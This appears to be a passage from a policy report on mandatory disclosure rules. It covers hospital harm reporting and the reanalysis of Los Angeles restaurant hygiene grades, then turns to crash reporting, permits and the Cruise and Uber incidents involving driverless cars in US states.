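The report cards covered deaths, which are hard to hide. Most harm in medicine is less visible, and much of it goes unreported even where the law requires reporting. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated, from doctors' reviews of a sample of Medicare patients' records, that hospitals' own incident systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed these patients, often because staff did not realize they should report them.

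State reporting laws captured little of the harm in hospitals. The inspector general estimated that about 12% of harmful events nationally met a state's definition of a reportable event. Hospitals reported an estimated 1% of all harmful events, or around one in twelve of those the laws covered.

When hospitals report so few events, a small change in diligence can affect the number of reports more than a real change in safety does. If hospitals went from reporting 8% of events to 10%, the number of reports would rise by an eighth even if harm had fallen by a tenth.

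The fracking study escaped this problem because monitoring stations supplied the figures. The restaurant studies had outside figures too, and still went wrong.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began grading restaurants A, B or C for hygiene and issuing cards to display the grade in the window. Posting the card was compulsory in some areas from the start and voluntary in others until the city adopted the rule. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores had risen by about 5%, that an A increased a restaurant's revenue by about 5%, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by about 20%.

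Jin and Leslie compared admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. They also used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a second comparison, since restaurant hygiene should not affect those. They estimated that compulsory grades reduced admissions by 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 26%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the policy debates it could identify.

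Ho and colleagues began to question the result while planning a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. They found that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect, because foodborne hospital admissions vary so much from year to year, and wondered why the effect had been so easy to see in Los Angeles. They collected hospital data for 1983 to 2009, as well as reports of the foodborne illnesses that California law requires doctors, laboratories and schools to report. The illness data are much richer, since Los Angeles in the late 1990s had about 1,700 laboratory-confirmed cases of salmonella a year but only about 210 hospital admissions for it.

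The longer records included one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which hit southern California in the mid-1990s, apparently because of contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. It barely affected the north. Cases peaked around 1994 and then fell as egg producers introduced testing and vaccination. Los Angeles had 25.2 reported cases per 100,000 people in 1994, 20.0 in 1997 and 11.8 in 1999. Neighboring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, had 24.8, 20.3 and 11.0 in the same years. Because their data began in 1995, after the peak, Jin and Leslie counted the end of the epidemic as an effect of the grades.

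Ho and colleagues then applied the original model to the southern California counties outside Los Angeles, none of which had changed its grading policy in those years. The model gave an estimated 27% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness there, the same as when they refitted it to Los Angeles.

They also found an error in the model itself. It assumed that, outside Los Angeles, foodborne illnesses and other digestive disorders followed the same trend. In fact they moved in opposite directions. On the logarithmic scale that the model uses, where −0.19 means a fall of about 17%, foodborne admissions changed by −0.19 in both Los Angeles and the rest of southern California. Other digestive admissions changed by +0.08 in Los Angeles and +0.09 in the rest of the region. A correct calculation takes the difference between the two areas for each kind of illness, then subtracts one difference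 from the other:

(−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = +0.01.

The original model instead gave southern California a single change of −0.05 for both kinds, the average of a fall and a rise. This also shifted its figures for Los Angeles slightly, so the calculation became

(−0.20 + 0.05) − (0.09 + 0.05) = −0.29,

which looks like a 25% fall in foodborne illness due to the grades.

Each correction reduces the estimate:

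| Version of the analysis (compulsory grades) | Change in foodborne admissions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, refitted, 1995–1999 | −27% | −36% to −16% |
| Separate trends for the two kinds of illness | −18% | −30% to −4% |
| The same, with data for 1993–2009 | −12% | −22% to −1% |
| The same, adding campylobacter, another common infection | −8% | −18% to +4% |
| Separate trends, southern California as the comparison, 1995–1999 | 0% | −18% to +22% |

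The last interval is wide enough to include both no effect and a fall almost as large as the one Jin and Leslie first reported. Ho and colleagues showed that the data give little reason to believe in the 20% fall, but they did not show that grades have no effect.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply under the same title. They agreed that the fall in foodborne illness in Los Angeles was not significantly different from the fall in the rest of southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that illness had been falling since 1994, four years before the first grade card went up. If the benefit had spread from Los Angeles, it should have appeared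 there first and grown as inspectors worked through more than 20,000 restaurants, but illness fell across the whole region at the same time and by the same amount.

The egg explanation is much stronger than the spillover explanation. Even if Jin and Leslie are right about spillovers, their original estimate would still be unreliable, because it depended on neighboring areas being unaffected.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Diners may well have preferred restaurants with an A, and restaurants may have cleaned up to get one. But inspectors can also become more generous when their scores determine the letter in a restaurant's window. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, as well as grade inflation in San Diego.

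New York City adopted letter grades for restaurants in 2010. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports on a study that attributes a drop in salmonella cases to the grades. As with Los Angeles, interpreting that result depends on whether an outbreak had just ended nearby.

### When disclosure worked

The five cases differ in who measured the harm, who could see the information, what they could do with it, and whether the activity could move elsewhere.

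| Disclosure rule | Estimated effect | Who recorded the outcome | Who could see the information | Could they act on it? | Could the activity move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracking forms | River salts down 9–14% | Water monitoring stations | Anyone | Yes, through the press and protests | Hardly, because the gas stays put |
| Mine safety records in financial reports | Citations and injuries down about 11% | Inspectors; mines, for injuries | Anyone, but now also placed before investors | Yes, by selling shares | No |
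| Data breach notices | Identity theft down 2–6% | Victims, through complaints | People affected | Only after the theft | Yes, but the duty follows the customer |
| Heart surgery report cards | Worse health for sicker patients | Medicare | Anyone | Yes | Surgeons could choose other patients |
| Restaurant grades | No clear effect on illness | Hospitals and laboratories | Diners | Yes, at the door | No |

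In every case, researchers could measure at least part of the harm without relying on the disclosing firm. This is a large part of why the fracking and mining results are credible. The Los Angeles estimate also had a good measure of harm, but it is not credible because its comparison group was bad.

All five rules also make information available to people outside government, so none of these studies shows what confidential reporting to a regulator would achieve. The only relevant evidence so far comes from the neonatal units whose infection figures stayed private.

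Disclosure had its clearest benefits where readers had reason to care and could penalize the company. Investors could sell shares in a mining company, and local campaigners could put pressure on a driller. But a breach notice arrives after the data have been exposed, and the recipient may have no practical way to leave a credit bureau or a hospital. Ho and colleagues cite a study that found patients chose better-rated nursing homes after report cards were published, but the effect was minimal.

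Where and how readers see the information also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp in San Francisco reduced customers' interest in low-scoring restaurants by 12%. A prominent warning on the worst ones reduced it by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to earn another. The mining result fits this pattern, since the safety records were already public before the law and had their effect once they appeared where investors would look. A report might therefore have much less effect in an agency's archive than in a place where people make decisions.

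Surgeons gamed the report cards because their published figures depended on which cases they accepted. A driller's form has no score to game, and a mine cannot choose which tunnels the inspectors visit. Where a law publishes a success rate and lets the reporter choose the cases, some of the improvement will probably come from the selection of cases. A company testing driverless cars could improve its figures in the same way if it reports failures per mile and decides which streets to drive on.

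These cases provide much less evidence on whether disclosure drives activity away. Oil, coal and diners are tied to a place, and companies have little to gain by moving to avoid the breach laws. The closest evidence is the small drop in new fracked wells, but operators may have drilled some of the missing wells in other states and never drilled others at all.

An effect of about a tenth may be an overestimate, because striking results are easier to publish and can go unchallenged for more than fifteen years, as the result on the Los Angeles grades did. Even if it is accurate, the effect would be hard to detect in crash data. A tenth of 4.0 injury crashes per million miles is 0.4, the same difference that takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to detect.

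## Crash and testing records of driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. About 149.5 million of them were in California, 92.1 million in Phoenix, Arizona, 21.1 million in Austin, Texas, and 8.6 million in Atlanta, Georgia. These states ask driverless car companies for very different amounts of information, so Waymo's record is the best available test of whether stricter reporting goes with safer driving. But the crash figures come from a federal order that applies in every state, so the rules differ less than they seem to.

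### The Standing General Order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021 and served it on 108 companies (Inside Global Tech, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting*, 2021). The order covers automated vehicles and ordinary cars with driver assistance that steers and brakes while a human supervises.

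NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, requires a company to report a crash if the driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so handing control back to a human just before impact doesn't remove the duty. The company must report a crash even if its vehicle touched nothing, for example if the vehicle's sudden braking allegedly caused another car to hit a wall. A customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story is enough to start the reporting deadline, even if the company hasn't confirmed the facts.

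The company has five days to report a crash in which someone was killed or taken to the hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist was hit, or an airbag went off. The same deadline applies to AV crashes that led to a tow. The company reports less serious AV crashes by the 15th of the following month, and only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the AV was the only vehicle involved, or the AV struck something. Late, incomplete or false reports can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million.

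Before June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to report every AV crash, however slight. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* gives the agency's reasons for relaxing these rules. Companies had to keep staff on call through weekends to meet the one-day deadline, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a notable crash. NHTSA also stopped requiring duplicate reports on the same crash and monthly filings from companies with nothing to report. It expects the paperwork to fall from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year.

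For researchers, the new damage threshold matters more than the deadlines. If a driver rolls into the back of a stationary AV and scuffs its bumper, the company may no longer have to report it. Such minor collisions are common. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Recorded crashes per mile would therefore have dropped in mid-2025 even if driving had not improved.

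NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to withhold three items as business secrets: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. Consumer Reports, in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, supported continuing the reports but objected to these redactions. The written account is often a reader's only way to learn how a crash unfolded.

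The order runs until April 2028. Federal paperwork law also requires NHTSA to seek periodic approval to collect the reports, and in 2026 it asked for another three years. Congress could replace the order sooner. The SELF DRIVE Act would replace it with a national crash database and bar states from demanding crash reports that the database covers, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Companies would also have to report their commercial mileage every quarter, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*. The bill would therefore end most state differences in crash reporting, but it would supply the mileage that researchers now lack. As of June 2026 it had not passed, and Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the House committee responsible for vehicle safety had left major AV provisions out of the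 broader bill it approved.

### What states and other countries add

Since companies file the same federal report wherever a crash happens, states differ in what they require on top of it.

California has always required the most reporting. Since 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies to report crashes during testing, whatever the damage. Until 2026, this rule did not cover cars in commercial service, but companies reported those crashes anyway. On April 28, 2026, the DMV adopted rules that require every permit holder to report crashes in the federal format, even if NHTSA drops its own requirement. The law firm Covington notes that robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when an AV breaks a traffic law.

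Arizona requires far less. Before running cars with nobody on board, a company must file a statement that the cars meet the state's conditions and a plan telling police how to deal with them. It does not have to give the state regular figures on miles or software failures, and it must report crashes to the state only as ordinary accident laws require.

Texas had no permit system for AVs until May 28, 2026, when its authorization rules became enforceable, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Commercial operators now need state approval, insurance, a plan for emergency crews and a device that records the car's behavior before a crash, according to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026). The device preserves evidence for investigators who ask for it, which is different from requiring operators to report it. Texas also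 takes complaints from the public. State law has overridden local AV rules since 2017, so cities can't add their own, according to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*.

Germany relies on stored data. A 2021 law requires the keeper of an AV to record 13 kinds of data, including when the car crashes, nearly crashes or develops a fault, and to give them to the Federal Motor Transport Authority on request.

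| Place | What companies must report | To whom | How fast | How publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US states | Crashes above the federal thresholds | NHTSA | 5 days, or by the 15th of the next month | Published, with up to three items withheld |
| California | Crashes, miles, system failures, stalled cars; hard braking in tests | State DMV | Monthly or quarterly for routine data; 72 hours for most traffic notices | DMV posts crash reports online |
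| Arizona | A statement and a police plan, but no regular AV reports | State transport and police departments | Before driverless operation | No regular AV data to publish |
| Texas | An application and a plan for emergency crews; crash data stay on the car's recorder | State DMV and public safety department | Before commercial operation | Public can file complaints |
| Germany | Stored data on crashes, near misses and faults | Federal Motor Transport Authority | On request | Not routinely |

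### Why California stopped counting disengagements

For years California was also the only state that required companies testing AVs to report annually how many miles they had driven and how many disengagements had occurred. Journalists regularly used these reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the reports as an example of the wider mistake of treating a regulator's monitoring data as if they were designed to compare systems. They note that the DMV itself described the reports as records of each company's own activity.

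Each company chose its own routes and decided for itself when safety required a takeover. A company that told its drivers to take over at the first doubt would report more disengagements than one that told them to wait, though the first policy is probably safer.

The reports also left out a lot of driving, including some testing outside California, tests on private roads and tests in simulation. A company could have its worst failures in Arizona and report only later, more reliable tests in San Francisco. Cars in commercial service were also exempt. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) puts test driving by all companies at just over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than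 half of them with passengers.

On April 28, 2026, the California DMV abolished disengagement reports. It explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that they mixed real failures with routine and precautionary takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had collectively opposed a plan to expand disengagement reporting and proposed counting system failures instead, and the DMV agreed. The companies had an interest in the outcome, but independent researchers had criticized the reports on similar grounds.

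Four measures replaced them:

- **Immobilizations.** A company must report when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely. The report gives the length of the stop and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks.
- **Hard braking.** Test vehicles must report braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, if it cuts their speed by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour). This applies only on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more.
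- **System failures.** A company must report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction has stopped the software from driving reliably.
- **Total miles.** Companies must report mileage in testing and in commercial service.

The immobilization reports should be the biggest improvement. Before them, the DMV learned of stalled cars only from the news and social media. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority complained that cars were blocking lanes for minutes to hours, and suspected that it knew of only a fraction of the 911 calls. Companies would also find it hard to leave out a stalled car, since bystanders can see it.

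Hard braking matters because following drivers may not stop in time. The Assembly paper cites a study in which 58% of the AV crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. A sensor can apply the braking threshold without human judgment. But the speed-limit condition excludes many city streets, and the DMV dropped a proposal that companies explain what caused each event and what they did about it. Companies had found this too laborious. These explanations were also the part of the report most likely to make engineers study their car's mistakes. The DMV can still ask about particular incidents.

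The system failure count still has some of the old problem, because the company decides whether a takeover was a response to a malfunction or a precaution. Route choice also still affects the new measures. And because the DMV changed the measures all at once, researchers have no earlier figures for stalls, braking or system failures to help them judge whether the new rules made companies safer.

### Crash counts without mileage

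Since 2021, companies have reported 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas to the federal government, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. California has the strictest rules and by far the most reported crashes, but these totals alone don't show whether its rules affect safety.

It also has far more driving. Dividing each count by Waymo's driverless miles, the only mileage available for all three states, gives about 9.0 crashes per million miles in California, 4.7 in Arizona and 11.3 in Texas, which makes Texas look worst. These rates are nearly as useless as the counts, because the crashes include those of other companies and of cars with safety drivers, while the miles cover only Waymo's driverless cars. If one of Waymo's competitors expanded in Texas, the rate there would rise even if the competitor's cars were very safe.

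The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization that insurers fund, tried to do the calculation properly. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) published the study as *Rise of the machines*, and IIHS summarized it in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers started with the federal reports from 2021 to 2024 and deleted hundreds of duplicates. They then removed cases where the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had taken place, which left 736 cases.

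Police records of human crashes omit most scrapes, so the researchers also had to decide which of the 736 a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted any crash that set off an airbag and excluded any where somebody complained of pain but left the scene. Only 22% qualified: 89 involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies. The researchers couldn't say which company was safest, because only Waymo had published its driverless mileage.

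Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles of driving themselves, or 1.3 per million miles. That rate was 68% lower than the 4.1 per million miles for human drivers in the same cities, which is based on 900,509 crashes over 222 billion miles.

Without the Standing General Order, there would have been no crash reports from outside California. The comparison also needed mileage, which no federal rule requires companies to report and which Waymo supplied voluntarily. A company with a good record has the most to gain from publishing its mileage, as Polinsky and Shavell's model of voluntary disclosure would predict. Companies that don't publish their mileage don't necessarily have bad records, but nobody can check. California's new mileage reports should make it possible to calculate crash rates for every company there, though not in Arizona or Texas.

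### One system under different state rules

Comparing one company's cars across states avoids the problem of different software. Waymo publishes its crash rates by city alongside rates for human drivers, taking its own crashes from its federal reports and the human rates from police records. The table shows Waymo's figures for crashes in which anyone was hurt next to the IIHS results for all crashes that people would normally report to the police.

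| City | Waymo miles, millions | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers, same areas | Difference | IIHS: all police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | Not studied |
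| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on these roads. The company's own analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes, and a later independent study by IIHS found 81% fewer. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

Waymo had more injury crashes per mile in California than in Phoenix or Austin, although California's reporting rules are stricter. Its two Californian cities together had about 0.76 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.56 in Phoenix and 0.52 in Austin. This is not evidence that California's rules do harm, because San Francisco's streets are harder to drive on than Phoenix's. Human drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix.

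Comparing Waymo with local human drivers partly accounts for that difficulty, but the largest and smallest reductions are both in California, at 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. The same DMV regulates driverless cars in both cities and collects the same forms. Because results vary that much under one set of rules, a gap between Phoenix and Los Angeles can't be attributed to the rules.

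Waymo's percentage reduction in injury crashes differs between cities for several other reasons. The injury crash rate of human drivers varies by a factor of 3.4 between cities, while Waymo's varies by a factor of 1.7, so differences in the reduction depend more on how people drive than on how Waymo's cars do. Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison will be inaccurate in a city where Waymo's cars do an unusually large or small share of their driving at night.

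People also report crashes to the police more reliably in some places than in others. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo adjusts the human crash rate upward to account for them. Without that correction, Waymo's overall advantage over human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that local reporting habits may differ.

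Such differences may explain why San Francisco is Waymo's best city in one study and, apart from Austin, which has very little data, its worst in the other. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the IIHS result of −35% may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes reach the police. If drivers in San Francisco seldom report minor collisions, the capture-rate problem also affects the human figures, making the human crash rate look too low and Waymo's advantage too small. This would matter less for injury crashes, which police record more fully.

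Chance has a large effect on the results for the smaller cities. Collision Repair Mag reports that the IIHS figure for Austin covers only about 555,000 miles. Human drivers average about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would have changed the result by about half. Waymo's newer Austin rate of 0.52 comes from roughly 11 injury crashes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.93, a range that includes the rates in all four other cities.

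Even California's larger numbers are too small to detect a modest effect. Suppose the state's rules had reduced Waymo's injury crashes there by a tenth, about the effect disclosure had for mines and gas wells. Waymo would have had about 113 of these crashes instead of 126, and chance alone could move either figure by about 20.

Using one company's cars also makes spillover very likely, because Waymo can send all of them the same software. A comparison between Waymo's cities could detect only local effects, such as the company programming its cars to drive more cautiously in California.

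Crash rates leave out some bad driving. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving after its cars went through construction zones at speed. The cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Such incidents enter the federal crash data only if they involve a crash. NHTSA now plans to define what an autonomous vehicle must be able to do and to test for it.

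### What Cruise left out

All these figures assume that companies report honestly. In October 2023 one of them did not.

Cruise, which General Motors owned, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to run paid driverless rides across the city at all hours. Within days its cars were blocking emergency crews and freezing at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. The DMV could formally sanction Cruise only by suspending or revoking its permits. It instead persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

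On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met officials from the DMV, NHTSA and other agencies the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. Staff intended to let officials see it in a video, but connection problems interrupted the playback in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned the rest from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the DMV the full video. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order also left out the dragging.

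Four agencies acted:

| Agency | What it did | When |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing | October 24, 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Approved a settlement with a $112,500 penalty for withholding information | June 2024 |
| NHTSA | Imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, and closer supervision | September 2024 |
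| US Department of Justice | Agreed to defer prosecution for a false report, with a $500,000 fine | November 2024 |

The DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash, saying that its cars posed an unreasonable risk to the public and that it had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations in every state, including Arizona and Texas, whose regulators had not suspended it. In November it recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behave after a collision. It never regained permission to run driverless cars in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in late 2024.

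The fines totaled about $2.1 million and came at least eight months after the crash. NHTSA had a reporting rule with penalties, but no permit that it could withdraw. Its settlement required Cruise to report how many cars it ran and how far they drove, which the general order doesn't require of anyone.

Reporting to the DMV had fast and serious consequences because the same agency controlled the permits. But that control may also have given Cruise a reason to keep quiet. It had just halved its fleet under pressure, and it could have lost the right to operate after another bad crash. One case can't show whether the threat of suspension does more to make companies careful on the road than to make them less candid after a crash.

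An earlier case shows what could happen to a company that did report. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign less than 2.5 seconds after rounding errors shut down its software. The company reported the crash, and the DMV quickly withdrew its driverless permit. NHTSA later found that Pony.ai had corrected the code immediately. By late 2022 the DMV had let the company test again, but only with safety drivers. Pony.ai lost its permit for about a year despite reporting honestly, while Cruise lost its driverless permits permanently.

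California has since given its regulator milder options. Under the April 2026 rules, the DMV can limit how many cars a company runs, or where, when and in what weather they drive, as it had informally persuaded Cruise to do. A company that reports a serious fault might then lose its night service instead of its whole business, so it has less reason to hide the fault. Britain has gone further in punishing concealment. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, makes it a crime for a licensed company to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information. The manager the company names as responsible can also be prosecuted, and the penalties are heavier if the concealed danger leads to a death or serious injury.

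## Where driverless car companies chose to test

Since 2014, California has required companies testing driverless cars to report more information than any other state has. If reporting duties drive testing away, California should have lost testing to states that require less. Some companies did move testing elsewhere, most famously Uber, which moved to Arizona in December 2016. But a company that leaves California escapes its permit requirements, restrictions and penalties as well as its reporting rules.

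### Uber goes to Arizona

In September 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in Pittsburgh, with a safety driver in each. Three months later it did the same in San Francisco, without the testing permit that California's DMV required. Uber said at the launch that it had looked at the question carefully and did not believe it needed a permit.

Uber and California disagreed about whether Uber's cars fell under the state's rules, which applied to cars that could drive without a person controlling or monitoring them. Anthony Levandowski, the head of Uber's self-driving unit, argued in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that Uber's cars needed constant monitoring and were no different from Teslas running the Autopilot driver-assistance system, which needed no permit. He objected to the classification and the permit, but did not complain about having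 to report crashes or disengagements.

On December 21 the DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars. Schneider (2016), in *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*, gives the DMV's reason, which was that it had issued them improperly because nobody had marked the cars as test vehicles. The next morning Uber sent the cars to Arizona by truck. "California may not want you," Governor Doug Ducey told the company when they arrived, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Did Governor allow Uber to test self-driving cars in secret?*

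Uber was already in Arizona before its dispute with California, although the timing of its move suggests that California's rules drove it out. It had been working with the University of Arizona since August 2015, according to Quartz's *Uber is taking its self-driving cars from San Francisco to Arizona*. Emails described in The Hill's *Arizona governor, Uber kept self-driving car program secret* show that it began testing in Phoenix in August 2016, four months before the dispute. (Ducey's office told ABC15 that the testing had never been secret.) On the day the trucks left, Kokalitcheva (2016) noted in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State* that Uber might have been planning the Arizona tests anyway, and the company declined to say. The dispute probably explains where those 16 cars went that week, but not why Uber originally chose Arizona.

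Uber returned to California in March 2017 and took the $150 permit after all, joining 26 other holders, according to Fortune's *Uber Gets Permit to Bring Self-Driving Cars Back to California* (2017). It tested about 20 cars there over the next year, according to Automotive Fleet's *Uber Ends Autonomous Car Testing in California*. Permit holders had to report crashes and disengagements, so Uber accepted the reporting duty within three months of leaving.

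By March 2018 Uber had 40 test cars in Tempe, near Phoenix, about twice as many as in California. Arizona's lighter rules may have influenced that split, but the two states' rules differed in more than reporting. California's permit also required special training for safety drivers and prior testing in controlled conditions. It barred companies from charging for rides, which probably matters more to a taxi company than filing an annual report.

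### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's cars in Tempe hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her earlier positions each time the classification changed. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for a second because Uber had designed it to allow for false alarms. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash,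 that braking avoided a collision in 17. The safety driver was looking away from the road while her phone streamed a television show. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one.

Arizona had not required Uber to submit any application or statement, because there was always somebody in the car. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the NTSB named the state's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor in the crash, along with Uber's poor safety management and Herzberg's impairment. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive safety drivers, and that the state have experts evaluate the plan before any testing.

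The NTSB was therefore calling for companies to get permission before testing. It did not urge Arizona to copy California's reports, and it repeated the criticism that counting disengagements gives companies a reason to leave the software in control for too long. It also noted that no comprehensive study had examined whether any state's rules made testing safer.

Reports would probably not have revealed the danger. Uber's own records listed 37 crashes and other incidents involving cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and the fatal crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit Uber's car, usually from behind. A regulator who read all 37 would have learned little about how the software handled pedestrians. California's disengagement reports would have come too late. A company that received its permit in 2017 did not have to file its first one until January 1, 2019, more than nine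 months after Herzberg died.

A review of Uber's testing plans might have done more to prevent its crash in Tempe. Pennsylvania's testing guidance, published four months after the crash, asks companies testing above 25 miles per hour to put two people in the front seats or give a lone safety driver extra training. Uber was testing in Tempe at up to 45 miles per hour with one person in each car.

Uber stopped testing everywhere after the crash. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that Uber let its California permit expire and that the DMV told the company any new application would have to address the investigations. When Uber returned to public roads that December, it chose a one-mile loop near its self-driving unit's headquarters in Pittsburgh.

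It also applied for a Pennsylvania permit, which state law didn't require. All six companies testing there had done the same, and the state asked each for more information before approving its application. Officials told the NTSB that companies valued the permit as a stamp of approval. Companies that want public trust may therefore choose more oversight than the law requires instead of joining a race to the bottom.

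### Fewer permits and more miles

The California Assembly Transportation Committee counted 36 companies with permits to test with a safety driver in June 2026, down from a "high of 58". Yet companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025. The two figures give opposite impressions of whether testing in California is growing or shrinking.

Permits fell more steeply than the committee's figures suggest. The DMV's yearly announcements, starting with California DMV (2019), show that the number reached at least 64 in February 2020 (California DMV, 2020). The DMV's list for October 2026 has 26 names, by a count of the California DMV page. The table covers the years for which both figures are available. Its third row uses CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles* (2021), and the rest use later DMV announcements.

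| Year to November | Test miles in California | Safety-driver permits at the next count |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.05 million | 62 |
| 2019 | 2.88 million | 64 |
| 2020 | Nearly 2 million | 55 |
| 2023 | 9.07 million | 38 |
| 2024 | 4.50 million | 31 |
| 2025 | More than 9 million | 36 |

A permit costs little, and a company can hold one without using it. Of the 60 companies that filed reports for 2019, 24 had done no testing on California's public roads. For 2024 the number was 20, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The number of companies that tested there fell from 36 to about 20 or fewer, a smaller drop in absolute terms than the fall in permits.

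Many of the lost permits belonged to companies that closed, merged or gave up. Uber sold its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, which reduced the number of companies by one without any testing having to move. General Motors stopped funding Cruise. Between March 2025 and October 2026, 11 names disappeared from the California DMV's list, *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*, and seven new ones joined it. Some of these changes may be the same business under a new name, as when Tesla's entry became Tesla Robotaxi.

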